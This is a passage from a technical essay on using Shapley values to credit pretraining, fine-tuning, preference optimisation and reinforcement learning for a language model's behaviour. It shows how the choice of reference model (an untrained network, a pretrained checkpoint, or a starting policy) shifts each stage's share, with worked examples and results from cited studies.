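Preference optimisation comes closest to a fixed change, at least in theory. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* proves this for direct alignment algorithms, a family of methods that includes direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO). These methods train on a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected answer *y*<sup>−</sup>. They compare the model in training, π, with a frozen reference policy, π<sub>0</sub>, which is usually the model that the stage starts from. Write *h*(*y*) for the log of π(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*), which measures how much more likely the answer has become. The training loss is the average over the data of

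$$g\bigl(\beta\,[\,h(y^+)-h(y^-)\,]\bigr),$$

where β is a constant and *g* is a convex function that differs between methods.

For IPO, *g*(*t*) is (*t* − ½)², which is smallest at *t* = ½. The experiments set β to 0.1, so if the labels for a pair always agree, perfect training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by exactly 5 relative to the rejected answer's. A preferred answer that was 3 behind under the reference policy ends 2 ahead, and one that was already 1 ahead ends 6 ahead.

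The general proof works in the same way. The loss depends on π and π<sub>0</sub> only through *h*, so one can find the best *h*, called *f*, without knowing π<sub>0</sub>. The trained model is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(*f*(*y*)) and then rescaled to sum to one. The rescaling depends on the reference policy, but it affects all answers to a prompt equally and cancels when two answers are compared. The change in their relative log-probability is therefore the same for every reference policy that gives all answers nonzero probability.

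The proof assumes that optimisation is exact and that the loss has its minimum at a single, finite set of differences between answers' scores. DPO violates the second assumption if the labels for a pair always agree, because its loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's.

The result makes a Shapley calculation over preference datasets much cheaper. If the developer trains on one dataset after another, using each new model as the reference policy for the next run, the changes add up and their order does not matter. The relative log-probabilities for any coalition *S* then follow from the starting model and the models π<sub>*i*</sub> trained on one dataset each:

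$$\log\pi_S(y|x)=\log\pi_0(y|x)+\sum_{i\in S}\bigl[\log\pi_i(y|x)-\log\pi_0(y|x)\bigr]+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

Nine datasets need nine training runs instead of 511.

Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the team tested the formula on nine sources of preference data and four starting models (SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5). They used IPO to train models on coalitions of three, six and nine sources, each in three different orders. On 512 held-out pairs, they measured how much higher the preferred answer's log-probability was than the rejected one's, and compared these gaps between models. They also repeated one order with three random seeds to see how much the gaps varied by chance. Neither changing the order of the sources nor replacing the trained model with the formula's reconstruction ever produced a difference more than twice the average difference between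 repeats. DPO gave similar results on the two starting models they tried it on.

The order test is indirect evidence that the reference policy doesn't matter much. The first of nine sources acts on the original model, while the last acts on a model that the other eight have already changed. If a source's effect depended heavily on its starting model, different orders should have produced clearly different models. But these starting models all come from the same original and may be quite similar. A direct test would compare the change one source makes to Llama 3.2 with the change it makes to Phi-3.5, which the experiment did not do.

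*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* reports Shapley values for four starting models, but these values can't isolate the starting model's effect on training. The paper calls the starting models base policies, but all four are instruction-tuned, so the empty coalition isn't a pretrained checkpoint. The researchers sampled 16 candidate answers per prompt from each starting model. A separate reward model then graded the candidate that each coalition scored highest, and the researchers standardised the grades over each starting model's candidates. If a source has a larger share for Qwen2.5 than for SmolLM, the cause could be the starting model's effect on training, a better set of candidates, or a different unit of measurement. Using one shared set of candidates and one reward scale would remove the last two explanations.

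Even then the shares could differ, because only the top candidate is picked. A dataset can raise an answer's log-probability by the same amount in two models but change which candidate is picked in only one of them.

### When the payoff has a threshold

In an invented example, stage A adds 1 to the gap between a good answer's log-probability and a bad one's, and stage B adds 1.5. If the payoff is the gap, their Shapley values are 1 and 1.5 for every starting model. If a benchmark instead records which answer the model prefers, the payoff is 1 when the gap is positive and 0 otherwise.

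| Starting gap | Payoff with neither | A only | B only | Both | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

From a starting gap of −2, neither stage is enough alone, but together they bring the gap to +0.5, so they split the credit. From −1.2, B is enough alone and A is not. Adding A never changes a coalition's payoff, so A gets no credit. From +1, the model already prefers the good answer, so neither stage gets credit. From −3, both stages also get zero, because their combined change of 2.5 is too small to make the gap positive.

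A benchmark score is an average over many such prompts, so a stage's Shapley value for the benchmark is the average of its Shapley values for the individual prompts. Each stage's share therefore depends on how many prompts start in each range. Changing the reference model changes those counts and so changes the shares, even though each stage's effect on every gap stays exactly the same.

Preference optimisation has this problem in practice. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, studied ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They derive what perfect DPO, or perfect reinforcement learning from human feedback, would do to a pair if a proportion α of raters prefer the answer *y<sub>w</sub>* to *y<sub>l</sub>*:

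$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The last term is a fixed change that depends only on the raters and β, and it is zero when the raters split evenly. Ranking accuracy measures only whether the total is positive, which depends on the first term and therefore on the reference policy.

Actual training moves pairs across the threshold even less often than the formula suggests. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on a dataset of human preferences. When held-out loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly. The pairs that the trained model ranked correctly were mostly those that the starting model already had right. An analyst who used ranking accuracy as the payoff would therefore give DPO a small share, even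 though the loss fell steadily and the gaps widened in many pairs.

### Fine-tuning as an overwriting stage

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual method for instruction tuning, has no reference policy in its loss. Suppose a proportion *p* of the training examples for a question give one answer and the rest give another. The loss is lowest when the model gives the first answer with probability *p*, whatever it did before. If training gets close to that minimum, it overwrites the starting behaviour.

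Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how much of a starting preference survives different kinds of further training. They used survey questions on which most US Democrats and most US Republicans give different answers. Their agreement score is the share of the model's answers that match the Democratic majority, counting only questions where the model gives either party's majority answer, so 0.5 means equal agreement. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B on answers that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic in steps of ten percentage points. The copies scored between 0.00 and 0.99. They then trained each copy again on each of the eleven mixtures, using fine-tuning, DPO or a reinforcement learning method called GRPO.

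A second round of fine-tuning brought every copy to equal agreement at some mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. Balanced DPO left the copies close to where they started. For three of the starting models, Liu and colleagues report the starting score and the range in which the later score fell, which is enough to bound the effect of each stage:

| Starting score | After balanced fine-tuning | Effect of fine-tuning | After balanced DPO | Effect of DPO |
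|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.40 to +0.60 | below 0.4 | 0 to +0.40 |
| 0.51 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.11 to +0.09 | 0.53 | +0.02 |
| 0.98 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.58 to −0.38 | above 0.6 | −0.38 to +0.02 |

If the second stage is the only player and the starting copy is the reference, the stage's share equals its effect. The same fine-tuning on the same balanced data therefore gets a share of at least +0.40 relative to one reference and at most −0.38 relative to another. Depending on the reference, an analyst would correctly report that the fine-tuning made the model much more Democratic or much more Republican.

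The scores of the two extreme copies started 0.98 apart and ended no more than 0.2 apart after balanced fine-tuning, so at most about a fifth of the difference remained. The same pattern held for Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, where a second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the initial preference of all eleven copies.

DPO's behaviour on the balanced data fits the formula from Chen and colleagues, in which evenly split labels add nothing. With unbalanced data, the copy that started at 0.00 reached the middle range only when the corpus was 70% Democratic, and passed it at 80%. The copy that started at 0.98 stayed above 0.6 when the corpus was 40% Democratic and dropped below 0.4 at 30%. DPO would probably cause such an abrupt change if it shifted the gap on many questions by a similar amount, because the agreement score counts only the model's top answer to each question.

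The loss function may not explain the whole contrast between fine-tuning and DPO, however. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for fine-tuning and 0.000005 for DPO, so each update could move the weights much further under fine-tuning. Perfect DPO on balanced data should leave the model unchanged at any learning rate. But with unbalanced data, a higher rate or longer training might have overcome more of the starting preference. It would be safer to say that these training runs overwrote or preserved the starting model than to say that the methods do so in general.

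GRPO neither adds a fixed change nor overwrites the starting model. In this experiment it had no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, yet the copy that started at 0.00 stayed below 0.4 even when every reward favoured the Democratic answer. The same rewards took the copy that started at 0.51 above 0.6. This is probably because GRPO learns from differences in reward among the model's own answers, here eight per question. If all eight are the Republican answer, they all get a reward of zero and the model has nothing to learn from. The starting model then limits what GRPO can change, so GRPO's share of the credit depends on the reference model even though GRPO doesn't drive the model to a fixed end point.

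### Starting from a pretrained or an instruction-tuned model

The researchers deliberately gave the eleven copies different opinions. Liu and colleagues also compared two starting points that developers use in practice, pretrained checkpoints and the instruction-tuned versions of the same three models. After fine-tuning on the party questions, the average scores from the two starting points differed by 0.02 on average across the eleven mixtures, and by 0.07 at most. The differences were larger on the training paths that continued to DPO or GRPO, especially with mostly Republican data. The instruction-tuned models started with stronger opinions, which the researchers suggest may explain the differences.

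Fine-tuning's share is the end point minus the starting score, so if two models have nearly equal end points, their shares still differ by about as much as their starting scores do, in the opposite direction. The analyst therefore needs a meaningful score for each starting model, and the pretrained checkpoints did not have one. Before any fine-tuning, each of them chose the first option listed for at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. Their agreement scores would mainly have reflected the order of the options, so the researchers left them out. Without meaningful starting scores, one can't tell how much fine-tuning changed these checkpoints' agreement, even though their end points are known.

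### Models with equal scores that respond differently to further training

Two models can have the same score after an overwriting stage and still behave differently. Liu and colleagues compared copies that all ended in the middle range after two stages but had different preferences after the first. They told each copy to ignore its earlier instructions and give the answer of the party it agreed with less. Copies that had been neutral from the beginning switched on 58% of the questions where they had sided with their preferred party. The rate was 7% for copies that had first learned Republican answers and 5% for those that had first learned Democratic answers. Each group contained only two to four copies, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large.

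Hidden differences like these can affect a later stage's share. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B partly pretrained on about 49 billion tokens. They continued training one copy for 500 million tokens on web text and another on text about harmful requests and critiques of unsafe answers. Both copies then went through identical fine-tuning, which included examples of refusal. Afterwards they scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general capability, and the copy trained on safety text was not ahead on any of the three.

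The next stage affected the two versions differently. The same DPO training, which rewarded helpfulness, lowered the web-text version's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety-text version's by 24.0. When Lu and colleagues instead used GRPO to teach the versions to find greatest common divisors, both learned the task equally well, but the web-text version's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety-text version's by 6.1. If stages can only be added in the order they were trained, these falls are the later stage's shares. Fine-tuning had nearly erased the difference in score between the starting models here, but the next stage's share still depended on which starting model was used.

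The safety-text version refused more often but was not clearly less harmful. It also refused more harmless requests, and a harmfulness classifier showed at most a weak difference between the two versions' answers. An analyst who used harmful output as the payoff might therefore see little effect of the starting model on DPO's share, even though the effect on refusals is clear.

The effect also shrank when the 500 million tokens were a smaller part of the model's training. On a slightly different set of test prompts, refusal fell 9.1 points less in the safety-text version than in the web-text version when the split came after 49 billion tokens. The advantage was 3.0 points after 504 billion, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Small differences late in a long pretraining run may therefore matter little. But two developers' models usually differ in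 much more than their last 500 million tokens, so an analyst shouldn't assume that they are interchangeable starting points for the next stage because they score equally after fine-tuning.

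## Random initialisation as the reference

Of the three candidates, the untrained network is the furthest from anything a developer would release. It has the same architecture (the number, size and arrangement of layers), tokenizer and initialisation scheme (the rule for drawing the starting weights at random) as the deployed model, but it has not been trained on any data.

Some developers publish the randomly initialised network. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, released the weights from before the first training step. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares these "step-0" networks with random networks made by redrawing every weight with the mean and variance of the trained weights. On several measures the redrawn networks were closer to the trained model, perhaps because training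 changes the typical size of the weights and redrawing preserves the new size. A stage attribution needs the step-0 network, because pretraining started there and the redrawn network already contains some information from training.

### One network or an average over many

An initialisation scheme defines a probability distribution over networks, and each random seed draws one network, which can behave differently from the others. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained networks 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which token each network rated most likely to come next. The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so an even spread would give each one 0.002% of the predictions. A 1.2-billion-parameter network with a GPT-2 design predicted the same token after 6.35% of the longest sequences. With another seed, it predicted a different token after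 10.20% of them. The effect was much weaker in a small network with a LLaMA-2 design, where the most frequently predicted token made up 0.07% of predictions at that length.

A preference like this could affect a benchmark score. If a network always rates the letter C above A, B and D, its accuracy on a four-option test is the proportion of questions whose answer is C. That might be 30% on one test, and a seed that favours B might score 22%. Averaging over many seeds should bring the score to about 25%.

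Watson, Kujawa and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation*, describe two ways to define a Shapley value when training involves chance. The payoff can be taken from one run with its random choices fixed, or averaged over all such choices. They discuss the random order of training examples, but the distinction applies equally to starting weights. The first definition explains a particular model, while the second explains what a training procedure does on average.

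Someone asking about a deployed model probably wants the first, but measuring how much the seed mattered would require repeating pretraining with several seeds, which takes too much compute. Averaging over untrained networks takes little compute because they only need to be evaluated. A reasonable compromise is to average the empty coalition's payoff over seeds and use a single run for each of the other coalitions.

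### What an untrained network scores

The standard measure in pretraining is loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over a vocabulary of *V* tokens, so its loss is close to

$$-\ln\frac{1}{V}=\ln V.$$

For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, this is 11.76 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The actual figure is usually a little higher. If a network's token scores before normalisation are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², the loss is about ln *V* + σ²/2. This is compatible with the preferences that Li and colleagues found, because they counted how often a token came first, and a token can come first with a probability only slightly above the others.

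Even the frequencies of common words have to be learned. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) tests how well language models encode the frequency of each token. Untrained Pythia models were about as far off as a uniform guess, but the error had almost disappeared within a few thousand training steps.

On a four-option test, an untrained network scores about 25% if the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters, and close to 0% if the network has to write out an answer. How this chance level affects each stage's Shapley value depends on the payoffs of the other coalitions. If tuning without pretraining has no effect, all coalitions without pretraining have the same payoff *c*. Every contribution by pretraining is then measured from *c*, while *c* cancels out of every contribution by another stage. Raising *c* from 0 to 0.25 therefore lowers pretraining's share by the full 0.25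 and leaves the other shares unchanged, unlike score substitution, which divides the change equally.

Safety measures are less straightforward because an untrained network gives useful answers to 0% of harmful requests, which is the best possible result, but also refuses 0% of them, which looks like the worst.

### Harmless because incoherent

An untrained network has a harmful-help rate of zero, so when it is the reference, every harmful answer from the deployed model counts as added by training. If every coalition without pretraining also has a rate of zero, pretraining can't receive a negative share, because adding it can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. Even if a developer halved the base model's rate by removing every dangerous document from the pretraining corpus, pretraining would still get blame and no credit.

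The same reference gives pretraining a lot of credit for refusals. Suppose the refusal rate in the invented three-stage game is zero without pretraining, 0.05 after pretraining alone, 0.10 after pretraining and instruction tuning, 0.60 after pretraining and safety tuning, and 0.90 after all three. The remaining responses are neither harmful help nor refusals, and they make up 100% of an untrained network's responses.

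| Stage | Share of harmful help | Share of refusals | Share of other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | +0.267 | +0.433 | −0.700 |
| Instruction tuning | +0.067 | +0.108 | −0.175 |
| Safety tuning | −0.283 | +0.358 | −0.075 |

Each row adds up to zero because the three rates add up to 1 for every coalition. Pretraining gets more credit for refusals than safety tuning does because pretraining turns noise into language, and a model needs language to refuse as well as to help.

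The proportion of coherent responses that are harmful can't be used to measure an untrained network. The network produces no coherent responses, so the proportion is zero divided by zero.

### Reinforcement learning without pretraining

The game also requires payoffs for coalitions such as reinforcement learning alone, and these depend largely on how often an untrained network would earn a reward.

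Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, work this out for a simplified learner that makes *T* yes-or-no decisions and gets a reward only if all of them are right. If it gets each decision right with probability *P*, it gets the reward with probability *P<sup>T</sup>*. With six decisions, a learner that guesses succeeds once in 64 attempts on average. If supervised training first raises *P* to 0.9, it succeeds in about 53% of attempts. Learning in the model therefore begins with a plateau, which supervised training shortens. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained OLMo 2 1B on school mathematics problems.

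The odds are far worse with a full vocabulary. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for writing an exact 14-word film quotation. A network that chose uniformly among 128,256 tokens would have less than a 1 in 10<sup>71</sup> chance of producing it at a given position, even if every word were a single token.

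Clay and colleagues used pretrained models, and even then the outcome depended mostly on how often a model produced the target quotation at the start. When only the exact quotation earned a reward, Qwen2-7B went from producing it in 3.52% of samples to 99.9%, Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 0.71%. All the models that started at 0.00% stayed there, including several that the researchers had trained not to produce the quotation.

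A dense reward, which gives partial credit for getting closer, changed this. Scoring each attempt by its edit distance from the quotation brought Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved a competition mathematics problem in 3.9% of attempts without any reward, 10.2% after training with a right-or-wrong reward, and 92.2% after training with partial credit for five intermediate steps. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours that are practically absent from the starting model.

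The evidence is stronger for rare behaviours than for absent ones. The two models that improved so much already succeeded occasionally. The researchers also trained a version of the mathematics model away from the right answer. Even when given partial credit, it still succeeded in 0% of attempts, although its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it was learning some of the steps.

Clay and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning in robotics and game playing often starts from random weights, with rewards for partial progress. The closest experiment with a language model is *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small T5 model from scratch with a short warm-up on ordinary text. The model summarised passages, a second model used the summaries to answer questions about them, and the first model's reward depended on those answers.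 The reward didn't rise in any of four runs, and the summaries turned into nonsense. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) similarly reports that in a simple grid world with a rare reward, agents trained from scratch learned nothing, while pretrained agents learned the task.

A payoff of zero is therefore a sensible first estimate for reinforcement learning alone when the reward is all-or-nothing, but it is less safe when the reward is dense. A zero can also be an artefact of scoring. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), some models that started reinforcement learning early in pretraining learned to give correct answers to multiplication problems but not to stop writing afterwards, so they seemed to fail at the task.

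### Instruction tuning without pretraining

Instruction tuning usually uses the same loss function as pretraining, on different text. Applied to random weights, it would teach a network something about language, starting with which tokens are common. The network would probably still score zero on a test of whether it helps with harmful requests, but its loss would fall a long way.

This leads to odd shares when the payoff is loss. Take invented values of 11.8 nats for the untrained network, 7.0 after instruction tuning alone, 2.5 after pretraining alone and 2.4 after both. In the real training order, instruction tuning reduces the loss by 0.1. Its Shapley share is a reduction of

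$$\tfrac12(11.8-7.0)+\tfrac12(2.5-2.4)=2.45\ \text{nats}.$$

Nearly all of this is credit for teaching basic facts about language that the deployed model had already learned in pretraining.

In data valuation, where there are thousands of players, Watson and colleagues leave out the smallest coalitions because the resulting models are so poorly trained that their payoffs are mostly noise. Leaving them out is harder to justify with three training stages, because contributions to the empty coalition have a weight of one third.

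### How pretraining raises the returns to reinforcement learning

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to measure how the effect of reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them on sequences of candidate moves. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a completely correct solution and 0 for anything else.

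Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted each model's puzzle score *R* as a function of the computing power *C* spent on reinforcement learning:

$$R(C)=R_{\text{ref}}+B\,(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}).$$

*R*<sub>ref</sub> is the score at a fixed amount of computing power, *C*<sub>ref</sub>, and *B* is the gain in score from a tenfold increase in computing power. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher at the same computing power. *B* rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Weakly pretrained checkpoints gained little. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, with checkpoints from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

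In a game with two stages, let pretraining alone have a payoff of *p*, reinforcement learning alone a payoff of zero, and both together *p* + *g*. Pretraining's share is then *p* + *g*/2 and reinforcement learning's is *g*/2. The chess results imply that *g* grows with pretraining, so longer pretraining raises reinforcement learning's share even if that stage is unchanged. With an untrained reference, pretraining receives half of the increase in *g*.

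The fitted line can't give the payoff for reinforcement learning alone, because the logarithm of zero tokens is undefined. Shen and colleagues also treat the line as a local trend that weakened on easy puzzles where strong models had little left to gain. But an untrained network would clearly perform poorly even in chess, where the vocabulary has only 81 tokens. A move takes four tokens, so uniform guessing would find a particular move about once in 43 million attempts.

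### Tests of what is inside the network

Untrained networks can score well above chance when the payoff measures their internal activity instead of their output. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used probes on number tasks, such as deciding which of two numbers in a prompt is greater. Guessing would give 50%, but probes on the untrained network reached 86% to 89%. He, Shen and colleagues attribute this to token identity. Even with random weights, the activations depend on which numbers are in the prompt, and the probe can learn which numbers tend to go with which answer. An analyst who assumed a reference score of 50% would credit training with 36 to 39 points that the untrained network already had.

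A larger network can also score higher before training. *The Direction of Ignorance* reports slightly better results for larger untrained models, because a regression has more dimensions to fit.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a feature score for one Qwen model of 0.801 after training and 0.608 with random weights, compared with 0.50 for chance. About a third of the trained model's lead over chance therefore came from the untrained network. The paper traces that part to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token.

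Heap and colleagues found an even smaller difference. They used sparse autoencoders to break a network's activations into many separate features, had a language model describe each feature, and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. In the larger Pythia models, trained and random networks had similar average scores. But features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, while those in trained networks became more abstract in later layers. With the average score as the payoff, pretraining would get almost no credit because the score doesn't capture this difference in abstraction.

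*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon, warns that feature attribution and causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. An untrained reference is most useful for internal measures, provided the analyst measures the reference's score rather than assuming it.

### Whether an untrained network is really "nothing"

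The main argument for random initialisation is that the Shapley shares then cover everything that training did. Any other reference model has already learned something, and the shares leave out whatever that earlier training contributed to its score.

This holds for the stages as long as pretraining is one of the players. But an untrained network still depends on the developer's choices, and even on data. Developers usually build a tokenizer from a large body of text, and they choose an architecture partly because earlier models with similar designs trained well.

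The Shapley calculation subtracts only what these choices achieve before training. If a better architecture lowers the final loss from 2.4 to 2.2 nats on the same data, the untrained loss stays near ln *V*, and the training stages get credit for the extra 0.2 nats. The tokenizer can also change the reference score directly. Increasing the vocabulary from 50,000 to 128,256 tokens raises the untrained loss by about 0.94 nats per token, although neither network can predict anything. Measuring loss per byte would correct for some of this, because a larger vocabulary usually needs fewer tokens for the same text. An analyst could make the architecture a player too, but would then have to choose another architecture for the coalitions without it.

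Li and colleagues can distinguish models that differ only in their initial seed, even after extensive training. The seed is therefore one of the causes of the finished model's behaviour, though the ability to tell such models apart isn't evidence that the seed affects anything users would notice.

Another objection is that nobody would deploy an untrained network. Training does start from one, so the objection matters little if the question is where an ability came from. It matters more if the question is whether a developer's decisions made a product more dangerous, because a developer choosing between two pretraining corpora will release a working model either way. The useful comparison is then between those two models.

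## A pretrained checkpoint as the reference

A pretrained checkpoint, unlike an untrained network, is a model that a developer has to decide what to do with. With it as the reference, an analyst asks what post-training changed. Only the post-training stages are players, so no coalition involves tuning random weights.

### What the choice leaves out

When the reference is a pretrained checkpoint, pretraining receives no share of the credit, so the analyst can't use the Shapley values to learn whether a cleaner pretraining corpus would have made the deployed model safer.

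The post-training stages also get all the credit for their interactions with pretraining. If the reference were an untrained network, they would share that credit with pretraining. For example, a model can give useful instructions for making a poison only if pretraining taught it some chemistry and post-training taught it to answer questions.

Using a pretrained checkpoint as the reference is reasonable for a developer who has finished pretraining and is deciding which tuning stages to run. The model already has its chemistry knowledge, whichever stages they choose. The same reference is misleading for someone comparing two developers' tuning methods, since a method can get a larger share of the credit just because it started from a checkpoint that responds better to it.

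### Two checkpoints with the same score

"The base model" can also refer to several models. For example, three of Instella-MoE's public checkpoints were saved before supervised fine-tuning. Other developers publish checkpoints from many points within a stage.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used such checkpoints to measure how the effect of reinforcement learning depends on where it starts. They took 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, 25 from pretraining and 12 from mid-training, and trained each for 500 updates on synthetic arithmetic word problems. Four runs per checkpoint used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then tested the models on 200 new problems.

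The checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both solved 3.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the four runs from the earlier checkpoint scored between 3.5% and 8.5%, and those from the later one between 16.5% and 55.0%. If reinforcement learning is the only player, its share averages 1.8 points with the earlier checkpoint as the reference and 27.6 points with the later one.

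Two references can therefore give the empty coalition the same payoff without being equivalent. The two checkpoints would be interchangeable under score substitution, which uses only their shared payoff of 0.035, but the shares differ by a factor of about fifteen when the analyst reruns the other coalitions from each checkpoint.

With four runs per checkpoint, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. All four paired comparisons favoured the later checkpoint, but the smallest p-value the researchers' test could give with four pairs is 0.125. The rest of the scan still makes a real difference plausible. The same training added an average of 0.4 points to a starting score of 0.5% at 34 billion tokens, and 79.5 points to a starting score of 2.5% at the end of pretraining.

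How ready a checkpoint is also depends on the task. Mao and colleagues tested a second task in which the model had to look up invented facts in its prompt and sometimes combine two of them. There, reinforcement learning raised the 462-billion-token checkpoint's score from 3.0% to about 97%. An analyst could conclude from this result that reinforcement learning does almost everything for the checkpoint, even though the arithmetic results would suggest it does almost nothing.

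### The same training data and rewards from two starting points

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so changing the starting model also changes the training data. Either change could explain a difference in reinforcement learning's share of the credit. Mao and colleagues separated the two using one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training.

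Each checkpoint generated four answers to each of 500 questions. The researchers then trained each checkpoint separately on each saved set of answers, rewarding each answer by a coin toss instead of by whether it was right. Within each comparison, the two checkpoints were trained on the same answers with the same rewards. The researchers ran all four combinations 16 times.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, but they can still improve a model. Although some updates harm the model, others happen to reinforce useful behaviour, such as working through a problem in steps, and a model that can already do this may then do it more often.

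The table gives the results under two scoring rules. The main rule was to search the model's full output for the answer. The second was to search only the text before any new question the model began to write.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Main rule: start (%) | Main rule: mean change | Second rule: start (%) | Second rule: mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +0.6 | 41.5 | −12.7 |
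| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | +4.5 | 14.5 | +23.9 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +2.9 | 41.5 | −20.3 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | +13.7 | 14.5 | +24.8 |

Under the main rule, the mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other checkpoint from both sets of answers. A few runs account for much of this advantage. With answers from the end of pretraining, only three of the mid-training checkpoint's 16 runs gained more than ten points, and one of them reached 80.0%. The other checkpoint's best run with the same answers reached 9.5%.

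Mao and colleagues planned six comparisons, and only one remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. It compared how far the two checkpoints' scores moved, up or down, after training on the earlier checkpoint's answers. The mid-training checkpoint's scores moved 13.6 points on average, and the earlier checkpoint's moved 1.8. The evidence that the mid-training checkpoint is easier to change is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is easier to improve.

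The second scoring rule creates a bigger problem for an analyst. Pretrained models often answer a question and then invent another, and the main rule could take a number from the invented question as the answer. The second rule cuts off this extra text. Under it, the score of the checkpoint from the end of pretraining rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, overtaking the mid-training checkpoint. With the end-of-pretraining checkpoint as the reference, the share credited to random-reward training also became negative. The researchers have not validated the second rule, so it isn't necessarily the right one. But a reference score is a weak basis for attribution if it can differ by 39 points between two reasonable ways of reading the same output.

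OLMo 3 had the same problem. Its checkpoint from the end of pretraining scored 15.5% when the researchers graded the full output and 53% when they graded only the first block of text. Post-training usually teaches a model to stop after its answer, so if the full output were graded, part of post-training's share would be credit for stopping.

Moving the reference slightly within mid-training can also change the sign of a share. In the main scan, the researchers gave each checkpoint eight runs of ordinary reinforcement learning with random rewards. The average change was +26.8 points from the checkpoint at 5 billion mid-training tokens and −11.8 points from the one at 13 billion. Individual runs varied so much that chance may explain a good part of the difference. No developer would use random rewards in a real training stage, and shares for training with correct rewards were much steadier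 over mid-training. At 11 of the 12 checkpoints, every run with correct rewards ended above 95%.

### How one per cent of the pretraining data can decide a later stage's share

The OLMo checkpoints differ in how much text they were trained on and, after mid-training starts, in the kind of text. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the content by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic word problems. Each problem takes a known number of operations to solve and has a setting, such as a zoo or a school.

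In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with up to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in a second. The researchers varied the amount of pretraining data from the second setting, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half from each setting.

Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, the transfer succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The measure was pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is right, counting only attempts whose intermediate steps are also right.

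An analyst who used each model's own pretrained checkpoint as the reference would give reinforcement learning almost no credit in the second setting at 0.1% exposure and a great deal at 1%, even though the reinforcement-learning stage was the same in both cases. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that one developer had a much better method.

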